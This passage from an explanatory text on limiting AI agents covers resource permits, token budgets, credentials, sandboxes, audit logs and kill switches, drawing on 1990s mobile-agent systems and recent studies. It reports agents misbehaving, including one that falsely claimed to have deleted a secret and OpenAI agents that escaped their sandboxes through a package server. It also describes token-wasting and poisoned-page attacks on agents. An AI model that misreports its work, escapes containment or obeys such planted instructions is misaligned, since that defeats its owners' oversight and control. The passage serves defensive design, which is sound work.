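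An agent can waste money even when it isn't stuck. The agents in the two-week test by Shapira and colleagues woke every half hour to look for work. If each check cost as much as a normal request to Claude in Dong and Lu's tests, 48 checks a day would come to about $9, or $270 a month at list prices, even if most checks found nothing to do. Dong and Lu switched off such automatic runs during their main experiments to limit their own costs.

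## Permits, budgets and other limits on what agents consume

A permit is a set of rights and resource limits that the platform attaches to an agent and enforces while the agent runs. It is a milder measure than switching the agent off, which reliably limits consumption but also ends the work. Mobile-agent systems had permits by the mid-1990s, and the budgets that developers now give language-model agents use the same idea. Imposing a limit is easy, but it is harder to count accurately what an agent, its child agents and any copies have used, and to choose a limit that stops an attack without stopping the work.

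### Telescript's permits

White describes two kinds of limit that a permit could place on an agent in Telescript, General Magic's mobile-agent system. A permit could grant the right to use an instruction, such as the one for creating other agents. It could also cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes or the amount of computation it could use, which White calls its allowance. *Telescript agents*, a university lecture slide, also lists a priority and the right to travel as parts of a permit. An agent could read its permit but could not extend it.

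The platform refused to let an agent use an instruction it had no right to, and destroyed any agent that exceeded a resource limit. A purchasing agent that ran out of time on its way back would therefore lose every price it had collected. To avoid this, an agent could impose a stricter, temporary permit on itself, which only triggered a notification if the agent broke it. White's shopping agent spends at most 90% of its time and computation on shopping and keeps the last 10% for the return trip.

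Three parties could each issue a permit: the agent's owner, the place the agent was visiting, and the region, meaning all the places on computers that one organisation ran. The agent could do only what all three permits allowed, so the lowest limit applied. If the workshop allows its purchasing agent 1,000 units of computation, the supplier's shop allows 600 and the region allows 800, the agent can use 600. The supplier can therefore limit the use of its processor, and the workshop can limit its spending, whatever the other allows.

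When the agent moved to a new place, that place's limits replaced those of the old one. Only the owner's permit covered the whole trip. An agent that visited ten shops, each with a limit of 600 units, could have used 6,000 units if the workshop had set no limit of its own.

### One allowance for the whole family

A Telescript agent could give the agents it created only the rights it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. This sharing prevents the runaway growth that occurs when every agent starts two more.

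Suppose an agent has 1,000 units and needs at least 10 to do anything useful. Each doubling replaces every agent with two new ones, which split its remaining units equally. After n doublings there are 2^n agents with 1,000/2^n units each. Three doublings give 8 agents with 125 units each, and six give 64 agents with about 15.6 each. A seventh would leave 128 agents with about 7.8 units each, too few for any of them to do anything useful.

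An allowance of 1,000 units can support at most 100 useful agents at a time, however they divide it, because each needs at least 10. Raising the allowance to 2,000 units lets the family double only once more. Real families would be smaller, because starting a child also uses some computation.

A shared allowance limits how much agents consume in total but not how fast, so all 64 agents could use their units in the same second and overload a small machine. It also counts only the children that an agent creates through the platform. A hostile host that copies an agent copies its permit too, and each copy has the full allowance. Gray and colleagues point out that Telescript assumed every machine was trustworthy. Limits that applied across several machines, such as the number of moves, were simple counters that decreased as the agent travelled.

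### A record that travels with the agent

The Dartmouth system, D'Agents, kept a similar count. Each travelling agent carried a usage vector, a list of how much of each resource it was allowed and had already used. The vector covered elapsed time and the number of generations below the original agent, as well as processor time, moves and children.

When an agent entered a group of machines under one administrator, the system lowered any allowance that exceeded what the agent's owner was entitled to there. Each machine added the agent's usage there to a list and passed it on. The system terminated any agent that exceeded its allowance for the group, even if the agent had used little on any single machine. An agent could check the list and leave the group before its allowance ran out.

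This works inside one university department because the machines trust one another to report usage correctly. If the agents travel over an untrusted network link, each machine must also sign the agent and its list so that nobody can change the figures in transit.

A signature doesn't stop a dishonest machine from writing false figures. A host could report that its own agent had used nothing after a week of heavy work, or that a competitor's agent had used its whole allowance, and the next machine would have no way to check. Gray and colleagues therefore conclude that machines that distrust one another have to ignore the usage vector, so each one treats an arriving agent as if it had used nothing.

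### Making agents pay

For such machines, Gray and colleagues planned to replace the record with money. An owner would give each agent a limited sum of electronic cash, and the agent would pay each host for the resources it used and split its cash with any children. Once the family had spent everything, the hosts would send its members home, where the owner could give them more money or end them. Hosts would have to trust only the banks that issued the cash, not one another's figures.

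Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1998), in *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents*, describe how an agent pays a host. Each bill is a small file with the name of the issuing bank, an amount, a unique number and the bank's signature. When an agent hands over a bill, the host sends it to its own bank, which forwards it to the issuing bank. The issuing bank checks the signature, confirms that the bill is unspent and records it as used. The host's bank then issues a new bill for the same amount.

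This also limits the damage from unauthorised cloning. A cloned agent carries copies of the bills, but each bill works only once, so the original and all its clones together can't spend more than the original had. Lam's passports could identify a cheating host only later, if someone compared two copies. The bank prevents the second payment immediately, but someone has to contact it for every transaction. A hostile host can also steal the money.

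For larger payments, Bredin and colleagues added an arbiter, a trusted third party with whom buyer and seller both leave a deposit. If one of them complains, the arbiter keeps the other's deposit. A trader makes no money by complaining falsely, and would probably lose its own deposit when the other side retaliated. But an attacker who only wants to hurt a competitor might accept that loss.

To set prices, they proposed sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If three agents bid 9, 6 and 2 for an hour of processor time, the first gets it for 6. An agent can safely bid what the hour is worth to it, since a lower bid would reduce its chance of winning without reducing the price.

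The drawback is what happens to agents with little money. Bredin and colleagues estimated that an agent's waiting time is at least

(1 − ρ)/(ln ρ)²

where ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy with higher bidders. At ρ = 0.5 this gives about 1.04, and at ρ = 0.9 about 9, so an agent waits almost nine times as long. In a simulation with one server and eight agents, the poorest agent gave up after a few transactions. Bredin and colleagues concede that the auction favours the wealthy too much. It would also let an attacker with enough currency shut everyone else out.

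The simulation had no attackers. The banks, the arbiter and the programs that charged for resources existed "in early prototype form", and a demonstration application used them to buy sound clips for a travelling salesperson. Gray and colleagues wrote that year that several other mobile-agent projects had similar plans but, as far as they knew, had built little. The Dartmouth group then published *Mobile-Agent Planning in a Market-Oriented Environment* (1999), which treats payment as a way to persuade sites to host strangers' agents. The group published *Computational Markets to Regulate Mobile-Agent Systems* in 2003, long after General Magic had withdrawn Telescript from the market.

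### Budgets for language-model agents

Bredin and colleagues thought people would almost inevitably tie agents' currency to real money. Language-model agents don't use a special currency, and their owners pay providers in dollars. The provider can act as the bank, because every copy of an agent that uses its owner's API key draws on the same account. But a limit on the whole account doesn't set separate limits for each task or sub-agent, so developers also put budgets into the software that runs the agents.

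Some of these budgets closely resemble Telescript's. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which each budget covers tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent delegates work to a child agent, the system deducts the child's budget from the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 1,000 tokens could give a child −500 and end up with 1,500. The developers fixed this in the next version, along with a fault that let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out.

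*Bounded Agents* proposes limits that can only fall as work passes from one agent to the next. They cover computing cost, the number of delegations, the number of irreversible actions and the total damage the agents could do. A shared total is still needed, because sub-agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed it. The proposal therefore has the surrounding infrastructure, which the agents can't change, keep a record for the whole session.

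Even a shared total can fail if several agents use it at once. Say $10 is left and five sub-agents each try to make a $4 call. If all five check the balance before any of them pays, each finds enough money and together they spend $20. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced this fault, and the agents overspent in all 30 trials. With any of three more careful designs, they never overspent in 30 trials. One was an ordinary counter with a lock, which makes each agent reserve its money before the next can check the balance.

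Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from public reports about 21 software frameworks between 2023 and 2026. Eleven entries in the wider catalogue involve the fault with simultaneous sub-agents. The collection shows that independent developers keep making the same mistakes, but not how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

Reserving money before a call is difficult because nobody can tell in advance how long the model's reply will be. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times what a call turns out to cost. At six times, an agent with $1 left can't make a call that would have cost 20 cents. A more exact method reserves close to the real amount but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. Neither method is fully reliable for reasoning models, because their providers may charge for hidden text that the limit on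 the reply doesn't cover. Alerts are even less reliable as a limit, since they arrive after the money has been spent.

### A ledger outside the agent's reach

*Bounded Autonomy*, from November 2026, combines several of these ideas into a defence against attacks that waste tokens. The host, which is the operator's own software, keeps the usage records, and the agent can't edit them.

1. Before work starts, the host divides the task into fixed subtasks. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones, which would bring new budgets.
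2. When a subtask is ready to begin, the host gives it a token budget based on what ordinary, attack-free runs needed. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
3. Every model and tool call goes through a gateway. Before a model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted reply. Afterwards it charges the actual amount and returns the rest.
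4. The host checks whether a subtask is really complete. For the workshop, it would look for the varnish order in the supplier's records instead of accepting the agent's word or a tool's "completed" message. It then replaces the old conversation with a short summary, so padded tool results don't follow the agent into the next subtask.
5. If the budget runs out or the agent keeps repeating itself without progress, the host freezes the subtask. It can then allow up to three recovery attempts per task. They all draw on one pool, which holds 10% of the task's tokens and never refills.

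At any moment, every token in the overall limit H is in exactly one place:

H = spent + reserved for current calls + subtask budgets + unassigned + recovery pool

With a limit of 300,000 tokens, for example, the agent might have used 120,000 and reserved 20,000, with 40,000 left in subtask budgets, 90,000 unassigned and 30,000 in the recovery pool. A new subtask moves tokens between categories but can't add any. As long as no call uses more tokens than were reserved for it, total use can't exceed 300,000.

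The researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks, such as changing flights and handling shop orders. The comparison agent had the same subtasks, step limit and deadline, so any saving was beyond what those limits alone achieved. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest strength of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task with plain caps | Tokens per task with the ledger system | Saving | Tasks completed with plain caps | Tasks completed with the ledger system |
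|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | −0.2% | 76% | 76% |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | Not stated | 3 points lower |
| Repeated padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

A limit on steps is a poor defence by itself, because the oversized result added about 733,000 tokens to a normal task without requiring many more steps. With the ledger system, it added only about 31,000. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a similar saving of about 74%. But the gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the experiment didn't test that limit separately, so it may account for much of the largest saving.

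The result for repeated padding is weaker than it looks, because the ledger system completed fewer tasks. Total token use fell, but dividing the tokens by the completion rate gives about 495,000 per completed task with the system and 482,000 without it. The small saving for false errors is weak evidence of how the system would handle endless loops, since the researchers injected at most four errors per task.

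In ordinary use, the system barely changed overall token use, which rose by 0.2% with Qwen and fell by 1.4% with DeepSeek. Telecom tasks used 9.1% more tokens with Qwen and 4.6% more with DeepSeek. Preparation is more demanding, because somebody has to define the subtasks and a reliable check for each one. The method for setting budgets also needs at least 19 example tasks under the researchers' settings. This preparation is realistic for reordering varnish, which follows the same pattern every time, but it would be hard for an open-ended request such as finding out why customers are returning chairs.

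The guarantee also holds only if attackers can't reach the host or bypass the gateway, and if the provider reports token use correctly. The OpenAI agents that gained administrator control of a package server show that a limit on the same network as the agents may itself need protection.

### How plain caps compare

Zhang and colleagues, who studied padded tool results in *Persistent Billable State*, tested four limits that need less preparation. The software running the agent checks them before it sends anything back to the model. At the middle setting, they were:

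- **Size:** at most 20,000 input tokens in a call and 50,000 in a session.
- **Growth:** no increase of more than 10,000 tokens from one call to the next, and no increase above 2,000 tokens that is also more than three times the size of the first call.
- **Steps:** at most five rounds of tool use in a row, three tool calls per round and 15 in total.
- **Cost:** no further calls once the session has cost more than 10 cents.

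Together, the limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks at the strict, middle and relaxed settings. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built seven sequences to test individual limits. Some grew slowly enough to avoid the growth check, but another limit caught each of them. None of the seven cost more than 10.5 cents. The limits also stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

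The growth check provided most of the protection, stopping attacks after about 4% of their total had got through. A plain cap of 20,000 tokens let through 26%. The cap stopped none of 1,050 harmless runs, while the growth check wrongly stopped two. The plain cap is a reasonable defence for an owner who can tolerate the larger loss, and it is much easier to understand.

The plain limit on steps interrupted all 60 harmless workflows that needed eight to twelve steps. When the researchers applied it only if the conversation was also growing suspiciously, it interrupted none of them, though the cost limit still stopped seven. The four limits together still stopped all 41 attacks. The researchers had used the same 60 workflows to design the new rule, so it may do worse on others.

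A fixed limit of 10 cents also stopped useful work. In a separate test with 24 tasks, agents completed 13, and the limit interrupted nine others with nine of their ten milestones reached. Another version released more money as the software confirmed progress, up to 16 cents in all, and its agents completed 22 tasks. Because that maximum is 60% higher, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the progress checks helped or the agents simply needed a larger budget.

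Shortening old tool results reduces the cost without stopping the agent. Agents had failed most of the tasks that depended on earlier information when the software deleted old results. When it replaced them with summaries of the facts instead, agents completed 10 of 12 such tasks with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. On another set of tasks with padded results, keeping the full text cost 21% to 30% more than using summaries. The software produced the summaries using fixed rules, so it needed no extra model calls. Such rules suit order numbers and prices better than a long argument, where it is less obvious what the agent will need later.

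Few public tools seem to contain any of these limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 projects for connecting agents to tools and found at least one working safeguard in 17. Only one project limited cost, and none had all four kinds of safeguard. The application that runs the agent is a better place for limits, and the search didn't cover settings outside the code, so the 82% of projects without a working safeguard can't be taken as the share of agents that run without limits.

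### When the limit does the attacker's work

The workshop's purchasing agent shows how hard it is to choose one spending limit for every task. At the list prices used earlier, a ten-call order costs about 22 cents and a hundred-call search for a new supplier costs $15.75. A limit of $1 per task would stop every long search. A limit of $20 would let a malicious tool raise the cost of processing each order to $20, or about $6,000 a month at ten orders a day.

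Setting separate limits for the two jobs solves most of this problem. If the limits are $1 for an order and $20 for a search, an attacker who stays just below the limit on every order can waste at most 78 cents each time, or $234 a month at the same rate. The workshop can reduce that further by comparing each month's average cost with the usual one. *Bounded Autonomy* also uses separate limits, automatically setting a different budget for each subtask.

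An attacker may also want the agent to hit its limit. Kelly and colleagues saw this problem in serverless computing, and the tests of *Bounded Autonomy* show how serious it can be for agents. Averaged over all strengths of attack, the system without its recovery pool completed 21% of tasks under repeated padding, 23% with oversized results and 31% with false errors. The pool raised these figures to 58%, 64% and 55%. A strict budget without a reserve would therefore have protected the owner's money but let an attacker stop most of the work.

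A reserve helps for the same reason that White's shopping agent kept 10% for the journey home. It also helps to divide the budget by source, so that each supplier's website can use only its own share of the workshop's tokens. A poisoned site can then exhaust that share, but the agent can still buy elsewhere. Someone also has to decide whether an interruption or an inflated bill would be worse. A workshop with two weeks' varnish in stock can let the agent stop and wait for a person, but one that has just opened its last tin might prefer to pay the extra $19.

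## Identity checks, containment and shutdown

A budget limits how much an agent can consume, but an agent can delete a company's customer records for less than a penny. Platforms therefore also have to decide which agents to admit, what each one may access, how to record its actions and how to stop it. Researchers had proposed mechanisms for most of this by 1999, many of which inspected a visiting program before running it. Current proposals focus on credentials, because the code of a language-model agent reveals little about what the agent will do.

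### What a signature proves

To sign an agent, its author or owner encrypts a hash of the code with a private key. The platform decrypts this hash with the matching public key and compares it with a hash of the code it received. If the two match, the holder of the private key signed exactly this code.

A program that wipes the supplier's disk would also pass this check, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the code does. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that a signature's meaning depends on who signed. An author's signature shows where the code came from but, like the shrink-wrap on boxed software, doesn't guarantee its quality. An owner's signature shows on whose authority the agent acts. An independent reviewer's signature can mean more, but good security reviews were hard to get in reasonable time. Many users still assumed that signed downloads were safe, which Jansen and Karygiannis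 thought could be disastrous.

A signature is even less useful for predicting what a language-model agent will do, because the agent's behaviour depends on the text it reads. The same signed agent may order supplies for a workshop after reading one web page and forward the workshop's email to a stranger after reading another.

### Checking the agent's state, route and code

State appraisal tests whether an agent could properly have reached its current state. The author and owner write the tests in advance and sign them along with the code. If the workshop's purchasing agent left home with £2,000, one test could require that the money spent and the money left always add up to £2,000. If a dishonest host raises the remaining £1,400 to £5,400, the total no longer equals £2,000 and the next platform gives the agent no rights. Under a milder test, an agent with week-old prices might be allowed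 to search but not buy.

The same host could instead raise a competitor's price from £24 a tin to £31. This would pass the check because £31 is a plausible price. The inventors of state appraisal conceded that it can't always tell normal results from deceptive ones, and Jansen and Karygiannis doubted how well the theory would work in practice. Today's agents make the problem worse because they keep their memory in ordinary language, so a planted note such as "preferred supplier" looks like something the agent could have written itself.

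Path histories record the agent's route in a signed list, much like the simpler version of Lam's scheme for catching clones. Each host's entry also names the next host. A supplier can then reject an agent that has visited a host it distrusts, or give it fewer resources. A host can still misbehave, but it can't later deny that the agent was there. Checking takes longer as the route grows. If every host checks all the earlier entries, a trip to 10 hosts requires 45 signature checks and a trip to 100 requires 4,950.

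Proof-carrying code lets a platform verify that a program obeys a safety rule without having to trust its author. The platform sets the rule, for example that a program must never touch memory outside its own area, and the author sends the program with a mathematical proof that it obeys. The platform works out from the code what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. Checking a proof is easy, even though finding one can be hard. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

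Early research showed that this worked for memory safety. Jansen and Karygiannis listed several obstacles to wider use, including the lack of a standard way to write the rules and the possible size of the proofs. Proofs also require precise rules, such as "never write outside this memory area". A rule like "buy only the varnish the workshop needs" is too vague. A proof could cover the software that checks a language-model agent's payments, but it could hardly cover the model's choice of supplier.

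### An identity for each agent

Most agents now send requests over the internet instead of arriving as code, so a supplier has to judge them by their credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes a common pattern of people sharing their own passwords with agents. If the workshop's manager does this, neither the supplier nor anyone who later investigates a disputed order can tell the manager from the agent.

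NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Much of the technology exists. With OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, the manager logs in to an authorisation server and approves certain rights. The server then gives the agent an access token that carries those rights, and the manager's password stays secret. (An access token is a credential and has nothing to do with the tokens in which language models read text.)

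Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. Like the machine-bound keys that guard against cloning, this doesn't protect against a poisoned web page.

In September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a laboratory demonstration with commercial products and asked the public basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication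 for an agent and whether its identity should last longer than one task. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The standards have been used in ordinary software for years, but the proposal contains no test of how well they control agents.

The project also starts with the easier case, agents inside a company, where an administrator can issue and delete every identity. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. The varnish supplier deals mostly with external agents. It cannot control how thousands of customers identify their agents, and a fraudster whose agent it has banned may be able to register another.

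Even with a perfect identity system, a supplier would still have to decide whether to accept an agent's order. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, writes that the identity layer now being built will show who is making a request but not whether to grant it. Knowing who is responsible for an agent is still useful, because the supplier can bill that party or phone them when the agent starts placing unusual orders.

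### Sandboxes and narrow rights

Once an agent is running, the platform has to control what it can reach. Long before mobile agents, security engineers had a model for this called a reference monitor. Every access must pass through this component, which nobody can tamper with and which is small enough to analyse and test completely.

Some mobile-agent platforms rewrote a visiting program so that it could use only its own area of memory. Others ran agents in an interpreter that refused dangerous commands. Safe Tcl, for example, used a second interpreter to screen commands before the main one could execute them. Jansen and Karygiannis warned that it took skill to write a policy that was neither too strict nor too weak. A sandbox also didn't replace resource limits, since Java, the most popular language for such agents, couldn't properly account for the memory and processor time each thread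 used.

Sandboxes are better supported by evidence than most measures for today's agents. In the OpenClaw tests, a sandbox that discarded changes after each session stopped every self-copying message from surviving a restart. But a sandbox's security also depends on the security of any outside service it can reach. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a package server that OpenAI had connected to the sandboxes.

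*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend single-use machines where possible, an approved list of network connections, and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave. They also advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. In the 1990s, by contrast, a malicious agent could attack only in the ways its programmer had thought of.

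Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications extends this to "least agency", under which an agent also gets no more freedom to choose its own actions than its task requires. Placing the workshop's standing order for its usual varnish needs no judgement, so a simple program could do it. The agent could then keep its freedom for finding new suppliers, where it is useful.

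OWASP has some evidence that giving agents too much freedom causes security problems. "Excessive agency" has moved to third place in its new ranking of risks for language-model applications, says Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity in the announcement of the ranking (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). The ranking combines experts' opinions with data on thousands of incidents. It shows where problems occur, but not how many incidents narrower permissions would have prevented.

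### A credential for one order

Suppose the purchasing agent has found varnish at a good price. Instead of using a permanent key to the company's account, it asks an authorisation server that it doesn't control for a credential with these terms:

- **Holder:** the purchasing agent, acting for the workshop
- **Permitted action:** one payment to Supplier A for varnish
- **Maximum:** £400
- **Delivery:** the workshop's registered address
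- **Expiry:** 15 minutes after issue, or on first use
- **Delegation:** none

At 14:00 the server issues the credential, which only allows payments to Supplier A. At 14:05 the agent reads a poisoned page containing instructions to pay a stranger, and the payment service refuses the payment. A thief steals the credential at 14:20, but it has already expired. With a permanent key that could pay anyone, either attack could have used up the month's £2,000.

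The credential wouldn't stop the agent from buying £390 worth of the wrong varnish from Supplier A. And if the server grants whatever the agent requests, a hijacked agent can get a credential to pay the stranger, so somebody has to give the server rules, such as a list of approved suppliers. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions, but they offered no answer.

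NIST warns that asking the manager for approval each time leads to consent fatigue. If an agent asks ten times a day, the manager soon clicks "allow" without reading the requests. Criminals already exploit this habit by flooding people with login requests until they accept one. Model providers are therefore working on "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions once. The manager then has only one document to read properly, although the plan may no longer suit what the agent has found a few hours later.

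### The Agent Control Standard

Even a narrow credential can be dangerous, depending on what the agent has just read. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* gives the example of a token for the chat service Slack, which is harmless while an agent posts meeting summaries but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the credential allows the action, so it treats both cases the same.

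The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, a separate project with the same initials, addresses this by checking actions while the agent runs. It defines how agent platforms should provide "hooks" through which owners can enforce safety policies. A hook is a point where the agent's software pauses and passes the details of an action to another program. The owner writes the policies separately from the agent, so the same rules can work on different platforms. OWASP also wants owners to be able to see what an agent is, what it can access, what it did and why.

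*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a "guardian agent" that receives this information and can permit, deny, modify or defer the action. If the purchasing agent tries to change the delivery address just after reading an email from outside the company, the guardian could hold the change until the manager has checked it.

The standard's first public version, 0.1.0, appeared on 27 May 2026. Zenity was the contact for the launch announcement, and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, was a founding contributor. Both companies sell agent security. By 2 September its owners had donated the standard to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which describes it as extending earlier guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement". OWASP's announcement and description contain no test results, so the standard is still a recommendation.

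The Agent Control Standard may be incomplete. An undated roadmap in a copy of its repository postpones a working agent that supports denying and modifying actions until version 3. That version would also add this support to the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and with one another.

The reference monitor is a good standard for judging the finished guardian. Every action has to pass through a hook, because the guardian can't apply a policy to an action it never receives. The guardian must also be small enough to test completely. A short list of rules can meet this condition, but a language model can't, and researchers have shown that attackers can trap such models in endless reasoning. It is probably safer to use fixed rules for payments and deletions, and a model to flag unusual cases for a person.

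### Records that the agent can't alter

Jansen and Karygiannis wanted a platform's audit log to record at least the name of the agent or user, the time, the type of event and whether it succeeded, and to be protected from unauthorised reading or changes. An agent shouldn't write the only record of its own work, because it may be wrong about what it did. In the two-week test, one agent reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. The gateway that carries out the agent's actions can write the log instead and store it where the agent doesn't have permission to edit it.

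A mobile agent that has to carry its results through untrusted hosts can protect each result before moving on. It leaves home with a secret key that its owner also knows. After Supplier A quotes a price, the agent uses the key to calculate a checksum for the quote, then switches to a new key and destroys the old one. Supplier B receives an agent without the old key, so even if B is dishonest, it can't change A's quote and produce a matching checksum.

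The protection fails if a dishonest host keeps a copy of the key and the agent returns, because the host can then rewrite the results from the agent's first visit. A later design by Karjoth and colleagues fixed this by having each host sign its entry and link it to all the previous entries and to the identity of the next host. The same linking is useful for a log that stays in one place, because altering an old entry breaks its link to every later one. Linking reveals the change but can't restore the original, so the owner still needs a second copy.

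Recording every conversation between agents would take a lot of resources, and an agent can pass every identity check and follow the platform's rules while still lying to other agents. Many security policies also shut down a service when it can no longer record events, so a flood of failed logins can take the service offline by filling the log. The platform can reduce this risk by warning an administrator well before the storage runs out.

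### Tracing an order back to its owner

Tracing one action through several companies is harder than keeping one good log. Suppose the purchasing agent passes an order for varnish to a sourcing firm's agent, which buys from a supplier's sales agent, which books a courier, and the varnish goes to the wrong address. Each company has recorded a different part of the transaction. If their clocks differ by three minutes, investigators may be unable to tell whether the address changed before or after the sourcing firm handed over the order.

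Jansen and Karygiannis wanted platforms with separate logs to share a common time or at least an agreed order of events. They also said that the law on agents' actions might differ between countries, so even a complete record might not settle who has to pay.

A proposal called Transaction Tokens would pass information about the original authority along the chain of people and agents, and help ensure that rights shrink with each delegation. The courier's system could then trace the booking to an order from the workshop and find that the order allowed only one address. NIST describes the proposal as work in progress. It will help only if every company in the chain uses it, and it can't correct a chain that begins with an agent using its manager's password, because the first entry will then name the wrong party.

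Better tracing also reduces privacy. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a purchasing agent that sends three messages to a seller, one to its home platform and then two more to the seller. The seller then contacts a credit agency and its bank. An observer can guess from this pattern that a sale has taken place, without reading the messages. Logs from several companies would reveal much more, including who the workshop's suppliers are and when it runs short of supplies.

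Jansen and Karygiannis suggest that a platform could hide an agent's identity from other agents and reveal it only when necessary and legal. This seems a fair compromise for purchases, where the supplier needs to be able to find the agent's owner after a dispute but doesn't need the name of everyone who asks for a price.

### Revocation, quarantine and the kill switch

A kill switch stops a running agent. It has to be outside the agent's control, since an agent with administrator rights could disable it, even accidentally. A kill switch alone isn't enough, because stopping the agent leaves its credentials valid, and a copy or child agent can keep using them.

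Mobile-agent systems could already withdraw credentials. They relied on certificates, which link a public key to its owner, and on published lists of revoked certificates. A platform with last week's list would still admit an agent whose certificate the owner had revoked yesterday. Access tokens have a similar weakness. To save time, many services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they still accept a revoked token until it expires.

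Child agents can extend this delay. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a one-hour token at 14:00 and starts a child at 14:55, which gets its own one-hour token. At 14:56 the workshop discovers a problem and revokes the parent's token. Services that don't contact the server stop accepting the parent at 15:00 but accept the child until 15:55. If the child can renew its token or start further children, this access can continue indefinitely.

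Two rules would close most of this gap. A child's token should never outlast its parent's, and revoking one agent's rights should stop renewals for all its descendants. In this example, both agents would lose access by 15:00. The server needs a record of which agent started which, and must be able to reach every system where the agents have accounts. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, an existing standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems.

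Revocation takes effect faster if services check every request with the server. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a task with 200 requests takes ten seconds longer. The checks also give the server a record of everywhere the agent has been, the same loss of privacy that Lam disliked in the early clone-detection schemes. They are probably worthwhile for payments, while short-lived tokens are enough for looking up prices.

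A cloned agent won't appear in the server's record of parents and children. Revoking the shared key will stop the clone from spending through the workshop's account, even if nobody knows where it is running. But the clone may have other secrets that the original could read, or have opened its own accounts. Leftover key material let agents back into OpenAI's systems, so the workshop has to replace every secret the agent could reach, not just the one it misused. It also has to search for copies until it can account for all of them.

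Quarantine cuts an agent off from its tools and the network but preserves its files. This can be better than deleting the agent immediately, since its memory may show which child agents it started and what it read before the incident. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, lists the usual steps: revoking the tokens, freezing the software that assigns work to agents, blocking outgoing connections and making the stored memory read-only. These steps take minutes, but deciding what kind of incident it is takes longer, and finding out what the agent did takes longer still.

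Companies have to do much of the containment work before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises them to list every key, role, service account and delegation token that an AI system uses. They should also decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking their business, and what harm could result from doing nothing. The workshop can switch off its purchasing agent and order by telephone for a week. A hospital whose agents schedule operations would need a slower and more selective plan.

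NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend practice drills, ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and restrictions on any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. After an incident, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. OpenAI's case supports this advice, because its agents soon got back on the internet after the company resumed the test. The case doesn't show that the ten practices together would have prevented the attack, and nobody has tested them as a set.

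Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A victim can't revoke credentials that another company issued or switch off an agent on another company's server. The victim can only lock the agent out of its own systems, as Hugging Face did, and try to find the owner. The practices tell developers to set up channels for outside reports and coordinate with affected parties, but following them is voluntary, and a victim first has to notice the attack and work out whom to contact.

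If no cooperative party controlled the machines a model was running on, there might be no owner to contact. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, argue for comprehensive emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

An owner who follows all this advice may end up with an agent that isn't worth having. The purchasing agent can't find a cheaper supplier if it can use only approved ones, and it saves the manager little work if it has to ask before every purchase.

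The best reply is that the limits can vary with the stakes. Jansen and Karygiannis had already suggested that an agent might read public prices without identifying itself, but should have to prove its identity before buying anything. The workshop could apply the same idea like this:

| Planned action | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Read public prices | Very little | None |
| Ask for a quote | Reveals what the workshop needs | The agent's own identity |
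| Reorder the usual varnish for up to £400 | A wrong or duplicate order | A credential for one order |
| Use a new supplier, change the address or spend more | A loss the workshop may never recover | The manager's approval |

If the agent places 300 orders a month and only 12 fall into the last row, the manager reads 12 requests instead of 300. The agent can still search anywhere, so the workshop keeps most of the benefit.

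This depends on judging the stakes correctly, and there is no agreed way to do that. The US agencies say some of their practices may depend on an incident's severity, but they leave severity scores to future work. Small actions can also add up. Five £400 orders would use the whole month's budget without any single order reaching the last row, so the workshop still needs a limit on the total.

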